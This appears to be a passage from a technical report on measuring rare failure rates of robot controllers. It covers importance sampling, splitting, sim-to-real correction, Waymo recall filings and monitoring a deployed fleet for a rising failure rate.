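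A defensive mixture helps here as well. If the tester tilts the noise in a share $a$ of whole runs and leaves the others alone, the correct weight for every run becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/W},$$

which never exceeds $1/(1-a)$ however large $W$ gets. Mixing at every draw instead would cap each factor but not their product. The mixture removes the enormous weights, but failures that the tilt doesn't reach will still turn up only in the ordinary runs.

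Scaling up all the noise is a bad way to provoke failures. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) multiplied the noise of four controllers by a constant and recorded how often each still succeeded. All four failed once the constant was far enough from 1. One, Cosmos3-Edge, predicts video along with the robot's actions and draws 506,880 random numbers for the video. It failed when the noise was more than 5% larger or smaller than normal. In that many dimensions, the overall size of Gaussian noise varies by only about 0.1%, so a 5% increase practically never happens in use. A tester who scaled the noise that much would see many failures, but each would have a weight below $10^{-500}$. A small shift in one chosen direction leaves the overall size almost unchanged, but the tester has to find the right direction.

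### The cross-entropy method

The best distribution to sample from would contain only failures, in their true proportions. All weights would then be equal, so the estimate would have no variance. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate. The cross-entropy method approaches it in stages, as Gao and Karniadakis (2025) describe in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*.

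The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as Gaussians with different averages, and starts from the natural one. After each batch of runs, the tester keeps the fraction that came closest to failure, often a tenth, and weights those runs to correct for how often they would occur under the natural distribution. The settings that best fit the weighted runs define the next distribution. The tester repeats this until all the selected runs are failures, then runs a final batch and computes the weighted estimate.

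Suppose a robot arm drops its load when a random sideways push exceeds four standard deviations. This happens about once in 32,000 runs, so plain sampling would need 3.2 million runs to estimate this rate with a 10% relative standard error. With large batches, the method moves the average push as follows.

| Round | Average push at the start | Pushes kept | Average push for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
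| 1 | 0 | above 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | above 4 (failures) | 4.23 |

In the last round, 59% of runs fail, and about 450 runs are enough for a 10% standard error. The three earlier rounds might take a thousand runs each.

If a push of the same size from the other side also makes the arm drop its load, the true failure rate is twice as high. A distribution centred on +4.23 will almost never produce a push below −4, so the method reports only half the true rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this kind of error for a simulated pendulum that could fall to the left or the right and had a true failure rate of about 2 in 100,000. The cross-entropy method learned to push in only one direction, and over ten trials of 50,000 runs its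 estimates were on average 54% too low. The estimates varied by only about 5 percentage points, so repeating the procedure would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

The researchers' own method lets the random push depend on the pendulum's current state. It learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning, and its average error was 4%. The reference rate was itself uncertain by about 7%, because it came from 10 million plain runs with about 196 failures. The researchers also tested a simulated F-16 with a system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Errors in the sensor readings, six at each of 200 time steps, caused a crash in about 7 of 100,000 runs. The new method's estimates were off by 9% on average, compared with 113% for the cross-entropy method.

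A fitted distribution can also be too narrow. In the pushing example, only the average push was adjustable. If the spread were fitted too, the standard deviation would be about 0.22, because pushes above 4 are nearly all just above 4. An occasional much harder push would then have such a large weight that the estimate's variance would be infinite. For Gaussian noise, this happens whenever the fitted variance is less than half the natural one and arbitrarily large noise values still cause failures.

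Gao and Karniadakis reduce this risk by adding a component that produces extreme values more often and reducing its share as the fit improves. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) first search for all the failure regions, then fit the distribution under a constraint that keeps the variance finite. They caution that a finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate for a given number of runs. The unsuspected fault in the glass example illustrates this, since the variance there was also finite.

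### Splitting runs that come close to failure

Splitting leaves the controller's noise and the scenes at their natural frequencies, so it needs no weights of this kind. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If a run has to pass levels $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K$ on its way to failure, with $L_K$ the failure itself, then

$$p=P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\dots\times P(L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

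For an arm carrying a cup past a person, the levels could be shrinking distances between the cup and the person's hand. The tester first makes $N$ runs in a simulator and records how close the cup came to the hand in each. In the method described in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), the tester then notes what share of runs got inside the first level, discards the rest, and replaces them with copies of the runs that got inside. Each copy restarts at the moment the original crossed the level and continues with fresh random numbers. The tester repeats this at each level and multiplies the shares together.

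If a tenth of the runs at each of four successive levels pass that level, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. With $N$ independent runs per level, the relative variance of the estimate would be about $4\times 9/N$. A relative standard error of 10% would then take 3,600 runs per level, or 14,400 in total, many of which would start partway through the task. Copies of the same run share a history and tend to end alike, so the number of runs needed in practice is higher.

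Generative controllers suit this method because they draw new noise several times in a run, so two copies of the same near miss can end differently even if the simulator adds no randomness of its own. But a π0.5 controller that makes only nine or ten draws in a run gives the copies few chances to diverge. If the layout of the scene alone decides the outcome, all the copies will end the same way, and the tester has to vary the scene as well. The method also requires saving and restoring the complete state of a run, which a simulator can do but a tester with a physical robot can't, for example when a cup is falling.

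Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, call the measure of closeness to failure the main factor in splitting's efficiency. They also warn that most runs die out before reaching failure if there are too few levels, while too many levels waste computing time. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) avoids choosing the levels in advance by discarding a fixed fraction of runs at each stage. It notes that splitting can find several separate kinds of failure because it doesn't assume where they lie.

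That advantage depends on every kind of failure being preceded by measurable signs. An arm that mistakes a person's hand for a dishcloth may stay a safe distance from the hand until it grabs it. If the early levels are based on distance, the tester will discard most of the runs that were about to end this way. As with the cross-entropy method, the estimate can then be too low in most tests even though its average over many tests is correct.

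### From traffic simulation to a walking robot

Developers of self-driving cars met these problems earlier, because a car's surroundings involve many random choices every second. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic because of the variance. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by letting the other cars drive normally most of the time and changing their behaviour only at a few critical moments. The importance weight is exactly 1 at every other moment, so only a few factors can make the product unstable.

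Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose when the surrounding cars should make dangerous manoeuvres. In ordinary simulated traffic, their test vehicle crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives of 400 metres. With the network directing the surrounding cars, it crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000, about 20,000 times as often. After the results were weighted to correct for the added danger, both methods gave about the same crash rate. Plain testing needed 190 million drives to measure that rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, while the new method needed about 91,000.

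Those 91,000 drives would include about 290 crashes, while plain testing reaches the same precision with about 30. The weighted test needs more crashes because their weights are uneven. This is a small drawback here, but it shows why the number of failures in a weighted test is a poor guide to its precision.

One variant of the training method produced many crashes but still underestimated the crash rate. The researchers detected the error because they had also simulated 234 million ordinary drives. Developers of a new robot controller rarely have such a check, and even this one was based on only about 37 crashes.

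*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the company Dense-AI, has since extended this approach to other robots. One test used a simulated controller for Go2, a four-legged robot. As the robot walks, the simulator places a bump or hollow near it, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. A small neural network, the criticality model, scores each combination by how likely it is to lead to a failure. If any score is above 0.3, the simulator favours high-scoring combinations 99% of the time and draws from all combinations equally the other 1%. If no score is above 0.3, it always draws from all combinations equally. It also stops favouring high-scoring combinations in a run once that run's accumulated weight becomes too small.

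From 119,990 weighted runs, He and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. The same number of plain runs would have produced about 43 failures and a standard error of about 15% of the estimated rate. The weighted test produced at least 681 failures, because 681 of the original controller's failed runs became successes in a matched test of an improved version. How much these extra failures improve precision depends on the weights. The paper explains how to calculate a standard error from the individual weighted outcomes. For Go2, it reports 95% bootstrap intervals, calculated by redrawing whole runs from the data many times and recalculating the rate each time. These intervals appear on a graph without the numbers.

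The rate applies to terrain drawn evenly from the 10,000 combinations, which may not resemble any real street or building. It also counts getting stuck or running out of time as failures, along with falling or hitting something hard, so it is not a rate of dangerous failures.

After six rounds of retraining and a change to the rule for switching between the old and new controllers, the estimate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. The same criticality model determined the training terrain, which controller acted, and the test terrain. If it gives a low score to a dangerous kind of terrain, the robot will get little training there, the new controller may not take over, and the test will seldom include it. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but a typical test would then underestimate the failure rate. A separate batch of plain runs, or test terrain chosen by a different model, would be a useful check.

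He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials on a real arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They estimated a failure rate of 11.15% for the original controller, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4. The interval assumes that the observed trials represent the full range of possible weighted outcomes, which is hard to justify with so few. The bound from Dietrich and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, but for 50 trials its last term alone is about 18 percentage points multiplied by the largest possible weight. On real hardware, importance sampling can therefore help testers decide where to look for failures, but 50 weighted trials don't yet support a strong safety claim.

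### Finding a failure is easier than measuring its rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, often by training a second program to disturb the system and rewarding it for causing failures with only plausible disturbances. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Falsification, adaptive stress testing and red teaming can all prove that a failure exists, often after far fewer runs than random testing would need.

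Falsification methods search for failures but don't show how often they happen. If a search makes a robot fail in 300 out of 1,000 attempts, that rate depends as much on how well the search finds failures as on how reliable the robot is. According to Delecki and colleagues, these methods also tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. Even the most likely failure may account for little of the total rate if there are thousands of slightly less likely ones.

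Search methods can use tools that would ruin a rate estimate. *LoRN*, for example, trains a small program to choose a controller's noise so that the robot succeeds more often. A tester could reward the same program for failures instead, but it can push the noise much further in one direction than ordinary noise ever goes. The failures it found would be real faults and perhaps worth repairing, but their weights would be too close to zero to affect the estimate.

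A search that finds failures can still give a lower bound on the failure rate. If a tester finds that the robot drops a pan whenever its handle points at the camera, and records from kitchens show this arrangement in 1 run out of 2,000, the failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000. The tester needs new runs in that arrangement to confirm that the robot always drops the pan, because the search selected its examples for having failed. A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper bound, because its runs concentrate on conditions that the search program rated as more likely to cause failures. An upper bound requires runs drawn from the operating conditions or from a mixture with known weights.

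## Can simulated runs stand in for real ones?

Simulated runs can often show which of two controllers is better, but they seldom give the right failure rate. Testers can correct the rate by repeating some of the simulated runs on a real robot. In one set of experiments, this saved at most about a quarter of the real runs, and it saves almost none when failures are very rare.

### Right order, wrong rates

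*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five controllers on a low-cost arm and in a simulated copy of its workspace. Each controller kept the same weights in both settings and started once from each of 45 matched layouts. One controller was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to plan the task and place the objects, while a VLA called Galaxea 0.5 grasped them.

| Controller | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate | Real ÷ simulated |
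|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 16% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 1.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 44% | 76% | 1.7 |
| π0.5 | 51% | 82% | 1.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 76% | 84% | 1.1 |

The simulator ranked all five controllers in the right order but underestimated every failure rate. The ratios in the last column differ so much that no single factor would correct all five rates. Some of the agreement on order was luck, since the last two controllers were only one success apart on the real arm.

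Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. The results for these five controllers fit that advice, but other simulators make tasks harder than they are in reality. In *SimFoundry* (2026), two controllers stacked dishes on a real robot without failing, while a third failed in 60% of runs. In simulation, the first two failed in 66% and 36% of runs, and the third failed in 100%.

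Researchers usually report two measures of agreement, and neither detects errors like these. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line, whatever its slope or height. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is based on pairs of controllers that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Each controller's violation is the largest gap in real rates between it and any controller it is misranked against, and the MMRV is the average violation across all controllers. A simulator that halved every failure rate would score perfectly on both measures. The dish-stacking results have a correlation of 0.88 and an MMRV of zero.

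Measures of how well a simulator ranks controllers can make a large error in a failure rate look harmless. The simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) ranked two controllers correctly in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real failure rates were 60% and 65%, so choosing the worse controller would have made little difference. But the simulated rates were 62.5% and 26%, so a user who relied on the second figure would have seen two and a half times as many failures as expected.

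### Physics engines

A physics engine stores the position, speed, mass and friction of every object. It calculates the forces between them in small time steps, 240 a second in Hickok's simulator, and renders images for the controller's cameras. It can also use the stored data to score each run automatically.

A simulator's predictions depend on values that someone has to measure or guess. Hickok's real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated runs but only 3 of 9 real ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a drawer that a real robot fails to open. When engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, the robot approaches the drawer in the same way but opens it easily. The engineers then have to find realistic values for the drawer's damping and for the catch that holds it shut.

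Both errors were noticed because the robots failed so obviously. An error in the simulated friction of a wet glass might change the outcome of one run in ten thousand, and a comparison over 45 layouts would almost certainly miss it.

Precision tasks are harder to simulate than ordinary picking and placing. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between one controller's simulated and real success rates was 0.96 across general tasks, but 0.74 when the researchers added three precision tasks.

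Comparisons of this kind have followed the example of SIMPLER, a 2024 simulator that copies the camera views, appearance and control of real robot setups. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested SIMPLER and two other simulators against 1,115 real runs of five controllers. The average rank correlation was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, where 1 means the controllers rank in the same order in simulation as in reality and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The real order was also uncertain. With about 45 real runs per controller under each kind of disturbance (five on each of nine tasks), chance could easily swap two controllers with adjacent ranks.

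Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) built RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks for testing controllers trained only on recordings of real robots. Each controller ran ten times per task, and the best, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of runs. For four of the controllers, the researchers compared the simulated success rates with scores from RoboArena's paired tests on real robots. Both measures put the four controllers in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. RoboArena's scores are Elo ratings, which show which controller tends to beat which but not how often each one fails, so the comparison can't show whether RoboLab's success rates are right. RoboLab also uses only rigid objects and has few tasks that need precise control of force.

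### Video models

A video model predicts the camera images directly, without calculating forces. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 that the company trained further on robot recordings. The model takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's next poses, and generates the images that should follow. The controller responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats. A tester can create a new scene by editing a photograph, without modelling the shape and weight of every object.

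The researchers checked the model against more than 1,600 real runs on a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, they compared eight versions of a controller on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. They also changed the scenes and tested the strongest version again. The model correctly predicted that added soft toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most.

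Each generated run lasted eight seconds, less than half the length of Cowling's successful runs with π0.5. The video model simulated contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. An error like this is hard to trace because a video model has no separate setting for mass or friction that an engineer could check.

Other video models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) both report higher scores in generated video than on real robots. One likely cause is that the training data contain too few failures. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeds, the model may show the object rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it.

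*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect using a physics simulator as the reference. The line fitted to the ordinary video models' predictions gave a success rate of about 9% for a controller that never succeeded. A model trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its errors nearly cancelled out across 24 test conditions, but a 7-point error in a single condition is still larger than the failure rate of a controller that fails in 5% of runs. *ProWorld* (2026) added failed interactions to the training data and also found fewer invented successes. This works only for kinds of failure that someone has already recorded or simulated.

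*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) trained a video model on failures as well as successes and reached a correlation of 0.98 with the real success rates of six controllers. But the model received each controller's recorded actions, so the controllers never had to respond to the generated images. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated RoboArena's tests for eight controllers in generated video, with the controllers responding to the images. The resulting ranking was close to the real one and took about 100 hours of computing on H100 chips.

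Generated runs also need a judge, because a video contains no record of the objects' actual positions. Google DeepMind used human judges, and *RoboWorld* used the language model GPT-4o. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, points out that the judge must decide both whether the run in the video succeeded and whether a real run would have ended the same way.

A simulator is particularly unreliable for testing a controller trained in it, because training rewards any behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), controllers trained in three rebuilt versions of a learned simulator earned higher predicted scores than a controller trained in the original. In a separate physics model, all three fell in every run, while the one trained in the original fell in 10% of runs.

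### Safety violations

Most of these comparisons concern task success. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, also compared how often robots broke safety rules, for example by knocking over an object while opening a drawer. They tested 12 combinations of task, condition and controller (three controllers in all), running each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times on real robots. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.09 for safety violations.

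Chance explains part of this difference. With 30 runs, a violation rate of 20% has a standard error of 7 points, which is enough to hide a modest relationship. The real scenes also only roughly matched the simulated ones, and an operator judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in simulation and in the real runs, so the simulator was useful for finding them. But good agreement on task success is no evidence that a simulator gives the right rate of dangerous failures.

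### Correcting the rate with paired runs

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few accurate measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and call their method SureSim.

Suppose a tester simulates $N$ scenes, and for another $n$ scenes makes both a simulated and a real run. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the real run in scene $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let $F_i$ be the simulated result for the same scene. The corrected failure rate is

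$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i).$$

If a controller fails in 10% of 10,000 simulated runs, and 100 matched scenes produce 18 real failures and 11 simulated ones, the corrected rate is 10% + (18% − 11%) = 17%. The real runs alone would give 18%, but those 100 scenes seem to have been slightly harder than average, since the controller failed in 11% of them in simulation, compared with 10% overall.

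The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, provided both sets of scenes come from the operating conditions. The expected value of $F$ is added once and subtracted once, so only the expected value of $Y$ remains.

A bad simulator does make the estimate less precise. The tester can reduce its influence by multiplying every $F$ by a weight $\lambda$. With unlimited simulation, the first average has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

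$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F+\lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and $r$ is the correlation between them in the same scene. The variance is smallest at $\lambda=r\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, where it equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-r^2)/n$. The $n$ real runs are then worth $n/(1-r^2)$ real runs without a simulator. In the table, the last column assumes that real and simulated results vary equally.

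| Correlation between paired results | Value of 100 real runs, best weight | Value of 100 real runs, no weight ($\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.7 therefore about doubles the effective number of real runs, and 0.9 multiplies it by about five. Below 0.5, the unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the simulator. The gain is smaller when simulated runs are limited. With ten for every real run and a correlation of 0.7, 100 real runs give the precision of 180, compared with 196 if simulation were unlimited.

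These are correlations between single paired results, which are usually much lower than the correlations between controllers' average rates that papers report. In Hickok's test, the correlation between the five controllers' rates was 0.90. But in 57 of the 225 pairs, only the real run failed, and in 10, only the simulated run failed. Together with the totals, this gives a correlation of about 0.46 between single runs, which would make 100 real runs as informative as 127 without simulation. Differences between the controllers account for part of this correlation, so it could be lower for a single controller.

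Badithela and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. They tested a diffusion controller on 60 real objects, each from five starting positions, and simulated up to 700 more objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7. Adding the simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real tests alone would have taken about 80 objects. The gain is smaller than the table suggests, partly because SureSim's intervals are valid for small samples and any distribution of scores, so they have to allow for differences between real and simulated scores anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score. For a VLA called π0, with a correlation of 0.59, SureSim reduced the number of real tests needed by just over 20%.

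The extra simulated objects came from a digital library instead of the collection used on the real robot. In the π0 test, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the real collection and 0.77 for the library, so the method lowers the estimate by about 5 points. The change is an improvement only if the library better represents the objects the robot will meet.

### Pairing two random runs

A real run and a simulated run can start from the same scene and still end differently, because a generative controller draws random noise in each. Using the same seed gives the controller the same noise in both runs, but the simulated images differ slightly from the real ones, so the movements soon diverge, especially after contact.

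The tester can make many simulated runs in each scene and use the share that fail as $F_i$. Badithela and colleagues used the same seeds and, for each real starting position, averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a 2 cm square around it.

Averaging simulated runs removes randomness only from the simulated result. Suppose the simulator is perfect and the tester runs it so often that $F_i$ equals the scene's true failure probability $p(s)$. The real result $Y_i$ is still a single random draw with that probability. If $\rho$ is the share of the variance in $Y_i$ that comes from differences between scenes, the correlation between $F_i$ and $Y_i$ is $\sqrt{\rho}$, and each real run adds as much precision as $1/(1-\rho)$ real runs would without the simulator.

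At $\rho=0.2$, close to the estimate from Cowling's object placements, even this perfect simulator gives 100 real runs only the precision of 125. With 20 simulated runs per scene the figure is 120, and with one it is 104. A tester who already knew that the simulator was perfect wouldn't need any real runs, but the purpose of the paired runs is to find out whether it is.

The two controllers from the start of the report, both with a 5% failure rate, are the extreme cases. One always fails in one scene out of twenty and never in the others, so a perfect simulator predicts every real result and the correction has no sampling error. The other fails with a probability of 5% in every scene, so knowing the scene doesn't help predict which runs will fail. Pairing real and simulated runs then helps only if the shared seed makes both fail together.

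### Very rare failures

Rare-event methods can measure a failure rate of one in a million inside a simulator, but the correction still has to come from real runs. The real failure rate equals

$$p_{\text{sim}}+P(\text{only the real run fails})-P(\text{only the simulated run fails}).$$

Suppose a robot drops a glass in 1 run in 10,000, but the simulated glass is less slippery and falls in only 1 run in 50,000. If a tester makes 1,000 paired runs, there is a 90% chance that no real run fails and a 98% chance that no simulated run does. If no run of either kind fails, every difference $Y_i-F_i$ is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate remains five times too low. A standard error calculated from those differences would also be zero, wrongly suggesting that the estimate is exact.

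Adding the simulated failure rate to a confidence bound on how often the simulator misses a real failure gives a valid bound on the real failure rate, but not a tighter one than the real runs give alone. Suppose a tester pairs 1,000 real runs with simulated ones, and no real run fails when its simulated counterpart succeeds. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than 0.3% of runs. Adding the simulated failure rate gives a bound of just over 0.3%, while the real runs alone, if none failed, give just under 0.3%. Showing that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 pairs, which is as many real runs as it takes to show that the robot fails that rarely without using a simulator.

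The formula $n/(1-r^2)$ still holds for rare failures, and a correlation of 0.9 would be just as valuable. But the tester can't estimate the correlation without seeing real failures. If the controller fails once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs about 100,000 real runs to see ten failures.

The closest published case is another test from Badithela and colleagues, in which π0 faced only easy starting positions and averaged a real score of 0.98. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05. The differences between them had a variance of 0.029, about twice the variance of the real scores alone (0.014), and SureSim did not reduce the number of real runs needed.

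A tester could learn the correction from common failures and apply it to rare ones, but this assumes the simulator makes similar errors for both. Peng and colleagues found that their simulator tracked task success well but safety violations hardly at all, which gives reason to doubt that assumption.

Simulators can still help testers decide which dangerous scenes to try on a real robot. Google DeepMind's researchers used their video model to look for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with real props.

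## Does a measured rate still hold after deployment?

A measured failure rate holds after deployment only while the robot runs the same software and meets the same mix of scenes as in the test. If the mix changes, testers can often recalculate the rate from their old results, but most of those results no longer apply after a software change. Operators can watch a fleet for a rising failure rate, and a runtime detector can stop some runs before they fail, but both methods miss failures and raise false alarms.

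### A different mix of scenes

As in the earlier example of bright and dim rooms, the failure rate depends on the mix of scenes. A controller that fails in 1% of easy scenes and 20% of hard ones has an overall failure rate of 2.9% in a test where 10% of the scenes are hard, but 8.6% in a workplace where 40% are hard.

If the mix of scene types changes after deployment, testers who recorded the type of each scene can correct the failure rate without any new runs. This is called reweighting: they multiply each type's measured failure rate by its new share and add the results. The new figure is less precise. With 900 easy runs and 100 hard ones, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the old mix and 1.6 for the new one, because nearly all of the new rate comes from the 100 hard runs.

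Reweighting assumes that each type of scene is as difficult in use as it was in the test. It also can't account for types that nobody tested. If 5% of the runs in the new workplace are of an untested type and the rest follow the 60/40 mix, the failure rate could be between 8.2% and 13.2%, and only new tests can narrow that range.

### Moved cameras and reworded instructions

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* shows how much a failure rate can depend on the type of scene. It tested six controllers on the simulated LIBERO tasks and on two altered versions of them. LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as the camera position, object layout or lighting. LIBERO-Para rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. The table gives the failure rates.

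| Controller | Ordinary tasks | Moved camera | New layout | Changed lighting | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.5% | 29% | 14% | 3% | 29% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.1% | 36% | 25% | 5% | 26% |
| FastWAM | 3.5% | 55% | 21% | 6% | 49% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 2.1% | 43% | 21% | 6% | 18% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 1.9% | 60% | 24% | 5% | 24% |
| Cosmos Policy | 2.4% | 27% | 16% | 2% | 30% |

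The researchers treat only the first three rows as strictly comparable, but across all six, a low failure rate on ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of the failure rate on altered ones. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, for example, failed least often on the ordinary tasks and most often when the camera was moved.

Changes in lighting did little harm here, whereas Cowling's real arm often failed to start moving in a dim room. The size and kind of change also matter. Cosmos Policy failed in 11% of runs with the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 30% of runs with those in LIBERO-Para.

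These results give a failure rate for each type of change but not how often each change happens in use. If someone knocks the camera out of place in 5% of runs, and the effect is as bad as in LIBERO-Plus, π0.5's overall failure rate rises from 3.5% to 4.8%. If the camera is permanently out of place, the rate is 29%.

### Closed roads

In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes thirteen events. On April 11 one vehicle in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. On May 18 seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

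Twelve of the thirteen events happened on two days. Such clusters are expected when every vehicle runs the same software, because if one vehicle mishandles a closure, the next may too. Thirteen events in a few places are therefore weaker evidence about the average rate than thirteen independent ones. The filing gives neither the distance driven nor the number of construction zones that vehicles handled correctly, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

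Waymo responded both times by restricting freeway driving, which changed the operating conditions instead of the software. It kept the first restrictions until it had improved how the vehicles detected and responded to closures. That fix did not cover the May events, in which vehicles entered the construction zones by a different route and the software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a recall for another rare condition, in which Waymo vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

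### When the software changes

An update can cause failures in scenes that its developers did not mean to affect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier Waymo recall of 3,067 vehicles, after some stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had long included a feature that keeps its vehicles from blocking buses, and it had not caused this problem. In August 2025, a release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then began to classify stopped vehicles as being in the bus's way, and the vehicles moved. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

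Driving before that release could not have revealed the fault, because the older software didn't have it. Likewise, tests run before a robot controller is retrained can't reveal faults that the retraining introduces. This is why, in Zhao and colleagues' driving example, an assessor who was only 80% sure that an update had made nothing worse needed more new miles than the original test.

Some evidence carries over to a new version of the controller. Records of how often each type of scene occurs describe the robot's surroundings, so they remain valid unless the new version goes to different places or takes on different work. Testers can also reuse their scenes, especially those in which the old version failed, although passing them again shows only that known faults haven't returned. Tests of unchanged hardware and of a separate stop function still count.

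Replaying old runs can put an upper bound on any rise in the failure rate after a small update. Engineers feed the recorded images and the same noise to both versions and compare the movements. If the movements are identical in 99.9% of the runs, the new version's failure rate can be at most about 0.1 percentage points higher, since identical movements would have led to identical results. This works when an update changes one rule or component. After retraining, almost every movement differs slightly, so the comparison gives no useful bound.

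### Watching for a rising rate

The betting method used earlier to test a single failure rate can also monitor a deployed fleet, which produces far more runs than any test. Suppose the accepted failure rate is 1% and the operator wants to know whether it has doubled. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.01, or 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99.

In this form the test reacts slowly to a late change. After 10,000 ordinary runs the score will typically have fallen below a trillionth, and if the failure rate then doubled, the score would need about 8,000 runs to climb back to 1. The usual remedy, CUSUM, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this reset, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the operator chooses how rare false alarms should be. The table gives approximate averages for independent runs.

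| Score that triggers an alarm | Runs between false alarms, at a 1% failure rate | Runs needed to notice a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 40 million | 2,700 |

The higher setting suits a large fleet because it makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and takes less than twice as long to detect a real change. A hundred arms working at the pace of Cowling's tests would complete 2,700 runs in 17 minutes.

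The number of failures the test needs does not depend on how rare they are. At the lower setting, it detects a doubling of the failure rate after about 30 failures. Waiting for that many is acceptable for dropped cups but not for injuries, so operators have to investigate each severe event individually, as Waymo did, or monitor near misses.

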